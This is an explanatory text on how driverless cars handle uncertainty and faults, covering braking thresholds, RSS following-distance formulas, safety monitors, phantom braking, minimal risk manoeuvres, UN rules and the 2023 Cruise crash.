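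The threshold depends heavily on f and L, which nobody can measure exactly. Motro and colleagues give the example of a missed collision ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 9%. Traffic also changes f: if a lorry close behind on a motorway raises it to 50, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. For a small animal, L is low. In *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), a Waymo product director explains that braking or swerving for some objects, such as chipmunks and birds, can itself be dangerous.

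The car also needs an accurate estimate of p. Motro and colleagues showed that an error in this estimate can increase expected harm by up to the error times (f + L). When f + L is 1,000, an error of one percentage point can add as much expected harm as ten needless stops.

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports results for a real detector in which a camera checks what the radar picks up. With the threshold set low enough to catch 99.4% of the obstacles, 66% of the detector's alarms were real. In the evening the share fell to 27%, because street lights and reflective surfaces interfered with the camera check. Obstacles made up a large part of the 317 test cases but are much rarer on an ordinary drive, so the share of false alarms there would probably be higher.

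Carmakers have traditionally preferred the opposite error for automatic emergency braking, accepting more missed vehicles in exchange for very few false alarms. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that they did so because a sudden stop frightens people and may cause a crash from behind. The paper proposes braking earlier and building up the force gradually, which gives the driver behind time to react and makes a false alarm less harmful. If f drops from 1 to 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, so the car slows for more phantoms.

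Railway engineers can set separate limits on false activations of a train's horn and its emergency brakes. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) cites a proposed limit of one false emergency braking per 10,000 hours for automatic trains. The limit for the horn can be much looser because a false blast doesn't hold up other trains, though it may disturb people nearby. At the proposed braking limit, a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis, each running 20 hours a day, would still make two false emergency stops daily.

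A car can also wait for more evidence. If its laser scanner sweeps the road ten times a second, waiting for one more sweep takes 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Longer waits are riskier. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was designed to delay hard braking by one second to reduce false alarms.

### How fast to go when the view is blocked

A parked van can hide an obstacle completely, which leaves the car with nothing to estimate a probability from. The usual default is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance the car can see. For speed v, delay t, braking rate b and sight distance d, this means

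v × t + v² ÷ (2 × b) ≤ d

A car that can see 20 metres ahead, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², can stop within that distance from at most about 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h. It covers 6.4 metres before the brakes act and 13.6 metres while braking. If a wet road cuts the braking rate to 3 m/s², the limit falls to 34 km/h.

The rule works for a fallen tree because the tree doesn't move. On a single-track lane, an oncoming car may cover half the distance, which leaves 10 metres and a limit of 30 km/h. If a child could step out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, the limit is 19 km/h. A car that allowed for a hidden child behind every parked van would drive very slowly down most city streets, so designers still have to decide how likely it must be that a child is there before the car slows down.

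A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how hard that decision can be. A Waymo car hit a child near a primary school during drop-off time. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact and did better than a human driver would have. The local limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. Children are more likely to run into the road there than on most streets, so there is a good case that the car should have been going more slowly before it detected the child.

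### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Following another car raises a similar problem, because the driver in front may brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, proposed rules for such situations in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Under these rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, and must treat right of way as something others give. It must also take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

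The aim is for the car never to cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in one, since a car surrounded by motorway traffic cannot stop the others from hitting it.

For following, RSS imagines that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes more gently than the front car. The smallest safe gap is

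gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest possible acceleration. The rear car can be relied on to brake at a rate of at least b_r, and the front car is assumed to brake no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, could accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be about 40.4 metres, or two seconds of driving.

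When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make the RSS "proper response". Within the response time, it must start braking at b_r or harder, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof.

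The assumptions matter a great deal, as the same example shows when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65 m |
| Rear car can brake at 8 m/s² | 13 m |
| Rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s² | 206 m |

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined these assumptions as part of a joint project with Intel, which owned Mobileye. A car cannot know how hard the car in front can brake, because that car's owner may have fitted better tyres or brakes. It cannot be sure of its own braking either, which gets worse with wear, heat, a downhill slope or a tight bend. Few people would want to use a car that assumed the worst about everything.

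Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car in the example can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², the rear car stops so much sooner that the formula requires no gap between them. But the rear car gains 1.9 metres on the front car before its better brakes take effect, so the cars collide if it starts any closer than that. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, and Koopman and colleagues supplied an extra formula for when the rear car does.

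One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as a dry flat road or an icy hill, each with its own braking values. The proof then holds within each set, and the remaining risk is that the car picks the wrong set. *SafeCast* (2025) instead tries to reduce excess caution by estimating the limits from how surrounding vehicles have been moving. This may work for the weather, which affects everyone's driving, but a driver who has braked gently all morning can still brake at 8 m/s² when a dog runs out.

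Under RSS, a car that fails to make the proper response is also responsible for the resulting crash. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that this rule can assign blame wrongly when departing from the proper response helps other road users. The formula also does not account for objects that the car has failed to detect.

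### Safety monitors

A rule like RSS is useful only if the car follows it. The main driving software is often too complicated for anyone to prove that it will, particularly if it includes neural networks. Engineers can instead add a safety monitor, a simple, separately checked program that replaces any command from the main software that would break a safety limit.

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software without risking the machine. It has a complex main controller, a simple backup controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Several times a second, the system goes through the same steps:

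1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where the machine could be by the next check if it carries out that command.
3. It tests whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.
5. The main controller gets control back once the machine is safe by a comfortable margin, so that control does not flip back and forth.

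The test in step 3 is called the switching condition. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses RSS for it. The decision module switches to the backup when the gap is no longer safe, and the backup makes the proper response.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry at 15 m/s, and the backup needs 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 26.25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch when the lorry is about 28 metres away. At that point nothing has gone wrong, and the main controller might have braked a moment later. But if the monitor waits until 20 metres, the car hits the lorry at 31 km/h even though the backup works perfectly.

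Most aircraft cannot stop in the air, so they need a different backup. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft with software too complex to verify fully, describes a similar setup with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. For a small fixed-wing drone that must not cross a boundary, the recovery might be a turn. At 25 m/s and a 45-degree bank, the turn has a radius of 64 metres, so a drone flying straight at the boundary must start turning at least that far away.

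### Monitors for learned controllers

The monitor must also have an accurate picture of the road. If it takes its list of objects from the main system, it will miss whatever the main system misses. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this by using its own laser scanner, mounted low on the front of the car, and its own small computer. The main system sends it only the planned path. The monitor works out the strip of road the car's body will cover along that path, including where the corners swing out on a bend, and ignores everything outside that strip.

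The monitor can brake for two reasons. The first is that an object has occupied the strip for several scans in a row, or is very close and blocks enough of it. The second is that the monitor has measured the object's motion and predicts that it will still be in the way when the car arrives, with little time left to brake. Strong evidence for either reason is enough, and the monitor can also combine weaker evidence from both. Because the first reason doesn't require a reliable estimate of the object's speed, the monitor can respond to something that has only just appeared.

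Pan and colleagues simulated an obstacle at the outer edge of the car's path on bends of various sizes. Their method detected the obstacle every time and prevented every collision. Of two simpler shapes for the monitored strip, one led to late detection and the other often missed the obstacle. But the tests used a single stationary object, and deciding what to ignore is usually harder on a busy street.

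*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) shows how difficult it can be to prevent collisions without braking unnecessarily. The system adds a simple braking rule to a learned driving model for a competition in a simulator. In one early setting, the rule would have braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but also in 29 of 46 runs where nothing was wrong. Most of those false alarms came from cars parked at the kerb. The camera software draws a rectangle around each car, and at an angle the rectangle's corners stick out further into the road than the wheels do.

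The competition's scoring made this less of a problem than it would be in traffic. A car lost no points for being hit from behind, and it could earn full marks for progress after covering 80% of the reference distance. A monitor tuned to such a score will brake too much.

A monitor with its own sensor and fixed rules can catch errors that a learned fear signal misses, but it has less information than the main system. For example, it may not detect that a pedestrian at the kerb has stopped to let the car pass, so it can override a good decision to keep driving.

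### The freezing robot

A cautious machine may not move at all if it is uncertain enough. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot problem". A robot in a crowd predicts where each person will go, and the range of possible positions grows the further ahead it looks. When the ranges overlap, the robot finds no path that is safe enough, so it stops or makes pointless detours.

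Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction isn't enough to keep a cautious robot moving through a crowd. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide meets a row of people with 1.5 metres between them. If each person could move half a metre either way, the gap could shrink to 0.5 metres, so the robot stops. If predictions are accurate to within 0.3 metres, the gap will be at least 0.9 metres and the robot can go. But if the people are walking only half a metre apart, even a perfect forecast of their present course will show no gap wide enough for the robot.

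People get through such crowds because others make way for them. Trautman and Krause therefore had the robot predict everyone's movements together with its own, including how people would adjust to it. But this depends on cooperation. A robot that predicts a person will step aside may hit someone who is looking at a phone, so it still needs to be able to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that a car trying to change lanes could wait for a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust, but in heavy traffic it would wait indefinitely and block the road behind it.

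### Harmless objects that stop a car

Excess caution can also come from a simple error in the rules. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, searched the planning software of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, for situations in which harmless objects would make the car give up. Their program placed objects such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles around a simulated car in ways that would not stop a reasonable driver from carrying on. It then kept adjusting the objects to bring the planner closer to a wrong decision.

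All three planners tested had such flaws. There were nine in total, seven of which could stop the car permanently. In one demonstration, a car stopped on an empty road because of boxes that were entirely off the road.

In Apollo, this happens because the software adds a margin of 0.4 metres around every stationary obstacle. It then checks whether the remaining space is wider than the car, which it takes to be 2.11 metres wide. Suppose a lane is 2.8 metres wide, with a box just outside each edge. The margins take up 0.8 metres of the lane and leave 2 metres, so the software treats the lane as blocked, even though the car would fit with nearly 0.7 metres to spare. A human driver would slow down and drive between the boxes, but this planner cannot use a smaller margin at a lower speed.

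Wan and colleagues relied on simulation and recorded sensor data, so their results do not show how often this happens on real roads, or whether commercial systems have the same flaws. They cite a video of a Waymo car delayed for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that were not blocking its way. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, which led them to suspect the planner. They also point out that somebody could exploit such flaws by leaving boxes beside the road outside a fire station.

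### Phantom braking and injured test drivers

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car brakes for something that isn't there. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints that driver assistance had braked unexpectedly. In May 2024 it opened another into Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), two Toyotas with Zoox's system braked suddenly, and motorcyclists ran into them from behind and were hurt. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, and NHTSA closed the case after finding that a software update had fixed the problem.

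Such crashes appear to be a small part of the total for Waymo. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo car was involved and someone was injured or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, but half of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Only a couple looked like possible phantom braking, including one in which the car stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Even so, when Waymo's cars did make mistakes, it was nearly always by being too cautious.

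Crash figures also leave out people hurt inside the car by a sudden stop. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reported in early September that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres had injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, some of whom needed months off work. The news site TechCrunch had reviewed records that employers file with the US workplace safety agency and found about two dozen injuries in 2024 and 2025, 16 of them at Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight at Zoox.

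BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox's drivers reported that their cars stopped for debris that did not exist. Some Zoox cars also braked abruptly when an internal fault shut down the driving system.

Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and both companies pointed to the millions of miles their test fleets had driven. The injury rate is low relative to that mileage. The cars were running software still under development, so the rate for paying passengers may be lower. But passenger injuries are harder to count, because workplace injury reports don't cover passengers, and a passenger may not report something like a sore neck.

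### The case for more assertive driving

Supporters of assertive driving argue that these drawbacks are avoidable and that caution can be unsafe in itself. Other drivers may not expect a car to stop where a person would carry on. They also take advantage of cautious cars. Wan and colleagues cite reports that Waymo's cars once struggled to leave stop signs because passing drivers would not let them in. If people find driverless cars too slow, they may keep driving themselves, with a higher risk of crashing.

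*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as requiring vehicles to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively. Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz told Berk that the company can adjust its system to match how people drive in each city, but that this does not mean it should. He wants regulators to decide whether they like how people drive there now.

The main objection is that assertive driving often means assuming that less could go wrong. Suppose a developer finds the 40-metre gap in the RSS example too long and assumes that the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8. The required gap falls to 32 metres, so the rear car follows 0.4 seconds closer. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 29 km/h. The rear car's passengers save a little time on every trip, but the people in the front car bear part of the risk.

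Defenders of caution can also cite Waymo's low crash rate in the IIHS study, which shows that a car can drive cautiously in city traffic without crashing more than people do. But some needless stops may not have contributed to that low rate, and it might be even lower without them.

Machines can sometimes act assertively without reducing their safety margins. A car at a stop sign can creep forward at 1 m/s to show that it intends to go. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², it can still stop in about 0.6 metres if the other driver doesn't give way.

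## How a driverless car brings itself to a safe stop

A cautious default usually delays a driverless car by only a few seconds, but a serious fault can end the trip. The car then has to find somewhere to stop, get there using whatever systems still work, and wait for help.

### From the fault to a standstill

Suppose a level 4 car is in the middle lane of a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when one of its two power supplies fails. A voltage-sensing circuit can detect this within milliseconds and disconnect the dead supply before it drains the other one. It is often harder to detect that the car has left its operational design domain, because changes such as rain getting heavier can be gradual. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024), the standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, does not cover how a car should detect its failures or decide to begin a manoeuvre, because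 the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers.

The car then checks which parts still work. Its brakes, steering and forward sensors run on the second power supply, but the sensors that cover the lanes beside it have lost power. To reach the hard shoulder, it would have to cross the slow lane, where it can no longer detect a lorry alongside, so it stays in its own lane to stop.

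Under the ISO standard, the car should aim for the safest stop it can achieve, not the quickest. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. Braking at 4 m/s² would halve both, but drivers behind would have less time to react. The car switches on its hazard lights as it starts to slow. Collision avoidance keeps running, so the car can still brake hard for debris in its lane. If the side sensors recover, the car could switch to a shoulder stop, but it may not return to normal driving on its own.

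Once the car has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, it applies the parking brake, which holds without power, and calls a remote operator. It can then stay there without further action, as a machine in a safe state must, but its position on the road makes the risk unacceptably high.

### Spare brakes, steering, power and computers

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. If the power assistance fails, a person can still push the brake pedal hard enough to slow the car, and turn the wheel by hand. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so its designers have to duplicate the equipment:

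- Braking: two units that can each build up pressure in the brakes.
- Steering: a motor with two separate sets of windings and electronics, which can still turn the wheels, with less force, after one set fails.
- Power: two supplies, with a switch that separates them when one fails.
- Computing: a second computer that can bring the car to a stop if the first one crashes. The main computer can keep sending it an up-to-date stopping path, so that it does not have to plan one from scratch.

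Waymo's public safety report describes a second computer that runs constantly in the background for this purpose, along with backup braking, steering and power.

The spare equipment only has to last until the car has stopped. Suppose a spare brake unit fails once in 10,000 hours, and the car needs 19 seconds to stop after the main unit fails. The chance that the spare fails by coincidence during those seconds is about 1 in 1.9 million. If the car drives on for another hour, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000. Kröger and Brettin found that European rules do not settle what a car should do after a partial failure, such as the loss of a spare power supply.

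These figures assume that the two units fail independently. If one in every hundred failures of the main unit has a cause that also disables the spare, such as a shared software error or water in a shared connector, at least 1 in 100 of those failures will leave the car with neither unit, however reliable each one is. Kröger and Brettin point out that the nuclear industry had the same problem with emergency generators, where adding more was not enough and plants needed different designs. For cars, this favours two brake units that work in different ways over two copies of the same one.

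### What counts as a minimal risk condition

SAE's J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable stop that a person or the driving system can bring about to make a crash less likely when the trip cannot or should not continue. EU law defines the minimal risk manoeuvre as one that aims to minimise risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. Neither definition is enough to determine whether the stop in the middle lane was good enough.

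The term "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous, as Bryant Walker Smith explains on the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. J3016 allows the condition to vary with the type of failure, so the term can mean the best stop a system can manage in its present state. But people also use it to mean the stop a working system ought to manage. Smith proposes calling the first the "attainable" minimal risk condition and the second the "expected" one.

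The stop a car can attain is the same as the stop expected of it when the problem lies in the road or in a part of the vehicle outside the driving system. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. The two differ when the driving system itself is at fault. Smith's example is a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer and can't detect whether its way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but it was expected to reach the shoulder, so the system has failed. The same applies to the car with the dead power supply.

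The ambiguity also affects which cars count as level 4, where the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If any stop the system can manage counts as a minimal risk condition, a car that always stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond would qualify as level 4, although such a car has long been the standard example of level 3. Under Smith's proposal, a level 4 car must stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. A weakness in the system's own design would not excuse it from this requirement.

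Smith concedes that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, the part that applies the brakes, could belong to either. If it counts as part of the vehicle, its failure excuses a stop in the lane, so manufacturers would have a reason to classify such parts that way.

### Choosing among stopping places

ISO 23793-1 divides stops into those in a traffic lane and those on the road shoulder. Its detailed requirements cover the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A car can reach better places to stop when more of its functions still work.

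| Stop | What the car must be able to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brake | Can leave its lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brake and follow its lane | Stands in moving traffic |
| Stop in another lane | Also detect traffic beside and behind it | Still stands in traffic, though perhaps slower traffic |
| Shoulder stop | Also find a clear shoulder and steer onto it | Takes longer, and many roads have no shoulder |

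Braking in a straight line can be dangerous even on a gentle bend, because the car can leave its lane. A car travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² needs about 62 metres to stop. If it goes straight on at a bend with a radius of 400 metres, it stops nearly 5 metres to the side of its lane's path, more than the width of a lane.

Smith had earlier ranked possible stopping places, from a stop on the spot, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, related stopping behaviour to the state of the vehicle and its surroundings. In *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021), Gyllenhammar and colleagues argued that cars need such rankings because their systems can degrade in many ways. A car with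 a full set of sensors can aim for the car park, then switch to the shoulder if it loses half of them.

The quality of the place is only part of the risk. According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar and colleagues would also count how often a car performs these manoeuvres and how quickly somebody resolves each stop. A simple version of the calculation is

expected crashes = number of stops × hours per stop × crash risk per hour

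Suppose cars in one fleet stop in a traffic lane a total of 10 times a year. Each stopped car has a crash risk of 2% per hour, and the fleet's operators clear it in six minutes. This gives an expected 0.02 crashes a year. Cars in a second fleet always reach the shoulder, where the risk is 0.1% per hour, but they stop 100 times a year and wait three hours each time. This gives an expected 0.3 crashes a year, fifteen times as many.

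A ranking of stopping places also leaves out the risk of getting to them. A car park five kilometres away is a poor choice for a car with failing brakes, even if it would be the safest place to stop.

### Stopping without looking

The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line without checking the surroundings. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that this should not be called a "minimal risk" manoeuvre. It can end in a minimal risk condition, but so can any other manoeuvre. To minimise risk, the car has to detect what is around it, estimate the risk of the paths open to it, and compare them.

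Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe under their assumptions.

How hard a driverless car brakes can determine whether the car behind hits it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the second stops about a metre short of it. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², the second hits it at about 41 km/h. A driverless car that can detect what is behind it could choose the gentler stop, provided the road ahead is clear.

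There is a case for keeping the blind stop as a last resort, because if the driving system has failed completely, the only alternative may be a car that keeps moving with nothing in control. J3016 has a separate name for such a stop, a "failure mitigation strategy", and treats it as a function of the vehicle, not of its driving system. The dispute therefore matters most when a manufacturer counts a blind stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre when arguing that its car is safe. ISO's straight stop is not necessarily blind, since the standard specifies what the car must detect during one.

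The 2026 paper is mainly about cars that call a remote driver when they reach the edge of their domain. Suppose a car cannot handle some roadworks, so a person drives it through from a control room, and halfway through the connection fails. The person can no longer stop the car, and the car's own system was not designed for roadworks. The paper proposes a separate system whose only job is the minimal risk manoeuvre, and would allow remote driving only where that system works. ISO 23793-1, by contrast, treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system. A separate system can still work in conditions the main one cannot handle, but it needs its own way of detecting obstacles, and designers must prove that it too can handle the roadworks.

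### When the driver does not respond

A level 3 car has a person to fall back on, but must also be able to stop if that person does nothing. UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for level 3 cars that keep their lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally applied at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

Under that version, the car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and keeps driving while it waits. Within four seconds it must make the warning more insistent and add something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure it may start the manoeuvre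 at once and brake harder. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among dozens that the UN vehicle forum might amend in June 2026, so a later version may differ on these points.

The distances are long if the car holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at exactly 4 m/s².

| | From 60 km/h | From 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while waiting | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance covered while stopping | 35 m | 163 m |
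| Total distance | 201 m | 524 m |
| Total time | 14 s | 19 s |

At 130 km/h the car needs more than half a kilometre. If it is approaching the end of the motorway, it can find this out from a map and make its request early enough. It gets no such notice of a broken sensor, so it has to be able to drive safely for up to 19 seconds after the fault. A level 3 car therefore needs spare brakes, steering, power and computing as well, even though a person is supposed to be its fallback. (How well people respond to takeover requests is a separate question.)

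The 10-second wait is a compromise. A longer wait would give more time to a driver who has been reading and needs to understand the situation, but a damaged car at 130 km/h would travel another 36 metres at full speed for every extra second. The braking limit is a similar compromise. At 2 m/s² the car would surprise the traffic behind it less, but it would need 326 metres to stop instead of 163.

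### What the new UN rules require

The UN vehicle forum adopted its global rules for machine drivers on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted on two identical sets of rules, one under an international agreement of 1958 and the other under one of 1998. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Thirteen countries voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to the 1958 agreement.

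Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 Agreement, is still in its objection period and will fail only if more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement tell the United Nations that they disagree.

The rules establish when a car must fall back to a stop. They call the resulting state a "mitigated risk condition" instead of a "minimal risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposal for accompanying guidance, the rules do not specify how the car should reach this condition or what the condition should look like. The proposed guidance expects the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

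"Mitigated" is a more accurate word for a stop in the middle lane, because it does not imply that the remaining risk is as low as possible. But the rules do not include the minimum standard Smith wanted, which would require a car to leave the traffic lanes whenever the road and the rest of the vehicle allow it.

Regulators will rely heavily on each manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe, and on monitoring after the cars are in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the UN drafters preferred this to strict tests with a pass mark. The approach suits fallback in one respect, because the best stopping place depends on the road and the fault, and no short list of tests could cover every combination. Some countries may add more specific rules themselves. China's representative said her country's regulation would build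 on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

The monitoring also has a gap. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. In April 2026 SAE pointed out, in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text did not define an unsafe place, and did not require a report when a car reached the condition in one or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. On that reading, a car that stopped just beyond a blind bend would count as a success in the data, although crashes and blockages on real roads show that the stopping place matters a great deal.

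### Leaving the stopped state

Most fallback rules cover only what happens until the car stops, but somebody still has to get it off the road. The European Commission's 2022 rules allow a fully automated vehicle to move again only after the system's own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The ISO standard is stricter and always requires a person to be involved before the car resumes its trip.

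Kröger and Brettin compared the EU rules with national ones. In Germany, a remote operator checks the manoeuvre the car proposes for returning to traffic, and accepts it or chooses another. If the car asks for an alternative, the operator must suggest one. In Switzerland, if the driving system cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may move it. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions in the EU rules for a car whose fault persists.

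An operator's basic choices are to have the stopped car rejoin the traffic, stay where it is, or "limp" to a better place with reduced abilities. Kröger and Brettin discuss how the choice depends on where the car has stopped and why.

| Where the car has stopped | After a failure | After leaving its domain or an unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Limp to the shoulder if possible | Check immediately whether it can continue |
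| Motorway shoulder | Compare staying with rejoining traffic or limping to the next exit | Stay until conditions improve, or limp to an exit |
| Lane in a town or on a country road | Move aside, unless moving would add to the risk | Move aside slowly, unless that is too risky outside the domain |
| Shoulder in a town or on a country road | Stay and arrange for someone to collect it | Rejoin traffic once the cause has gone |

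Even if a car stopped on the shoulder is working, it may be safer to leave it there. A car that stopped for heavy rain, for example, still has to accelerate from a standstill into motorway traffic once the rain has passed. Moving a car that has stopped in a lane is also risky. The connection could drop while the car is moving, or the fault could make it swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers who have got used to steering around it may not expect it to move.

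Kröger and Brettin explored how such situations might develop by working through five of their nearly thirty reasons for a fallback in brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. They started from an event, such as a loss of power, and asked a series of yes-or-no questions that led to different outcomes. In most cases the car could stop as intended. In some, it would have kept driving, either breaking traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for, which raises the question of whether somebody should monitor the car continuously. The method did not assign probabilities, so it can show which outcomes are possible but not how often they would happen.

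Sometimes every option is unacceptably risky. Suppose a car with a steering fault has stopped at night in a motorway lane, just beyond a bend, and its operator is allowed to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash. Waiting 20 minutes for a recovery truck carries a 1 in 50 chance. Driving slowly to the shoulder carries a 1 in 200 chance, because the car may swerve. If those estimates are right, the operator should move the car, but the risk is still 50 times the limit. Kröger and Brettin warn that such decisions could cause legal problems. An operator who moves the car and causes a crash may be easier to blame than one who left it where it was, even if moving it was the better choice.

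The main suggestion is to change the operational design domain so that a car drives only where it could reach an acceptable stop, even if it could handle ordinary driving elsewhere. The paper on remote driving proposes a similar limit. Such a limit would close some useful roads to driverless cars. A car approaching a two-kilometre bridge with no shoulder, for example, would have to take another route or carry enough backup equipment to finish the crossing after a fault. The full crossing takes 90 seconds at 80 km/h.

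## When the fallback failed

In the best-known failure of a fallback, a driverless car dragged a woman underneath it as it pulled over. Restricting driverless cars to roads where they can stop acceptably would not have prevented this, because the car was in the kerbside lane of an ordinary city street. Fallbacks have also failed when many cars stopped at once and blocked the roads, and when a car drove on into danger because nothing made it stop.

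### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A Nissan had just struck her and knocked her into the taxi's path. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis of the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
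|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto a crossing against the signal. The Cruise car is accelerating towards it. |
| −4.7 | She has crossed the Cruise car's lane and stops in the next one, because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it. |
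| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
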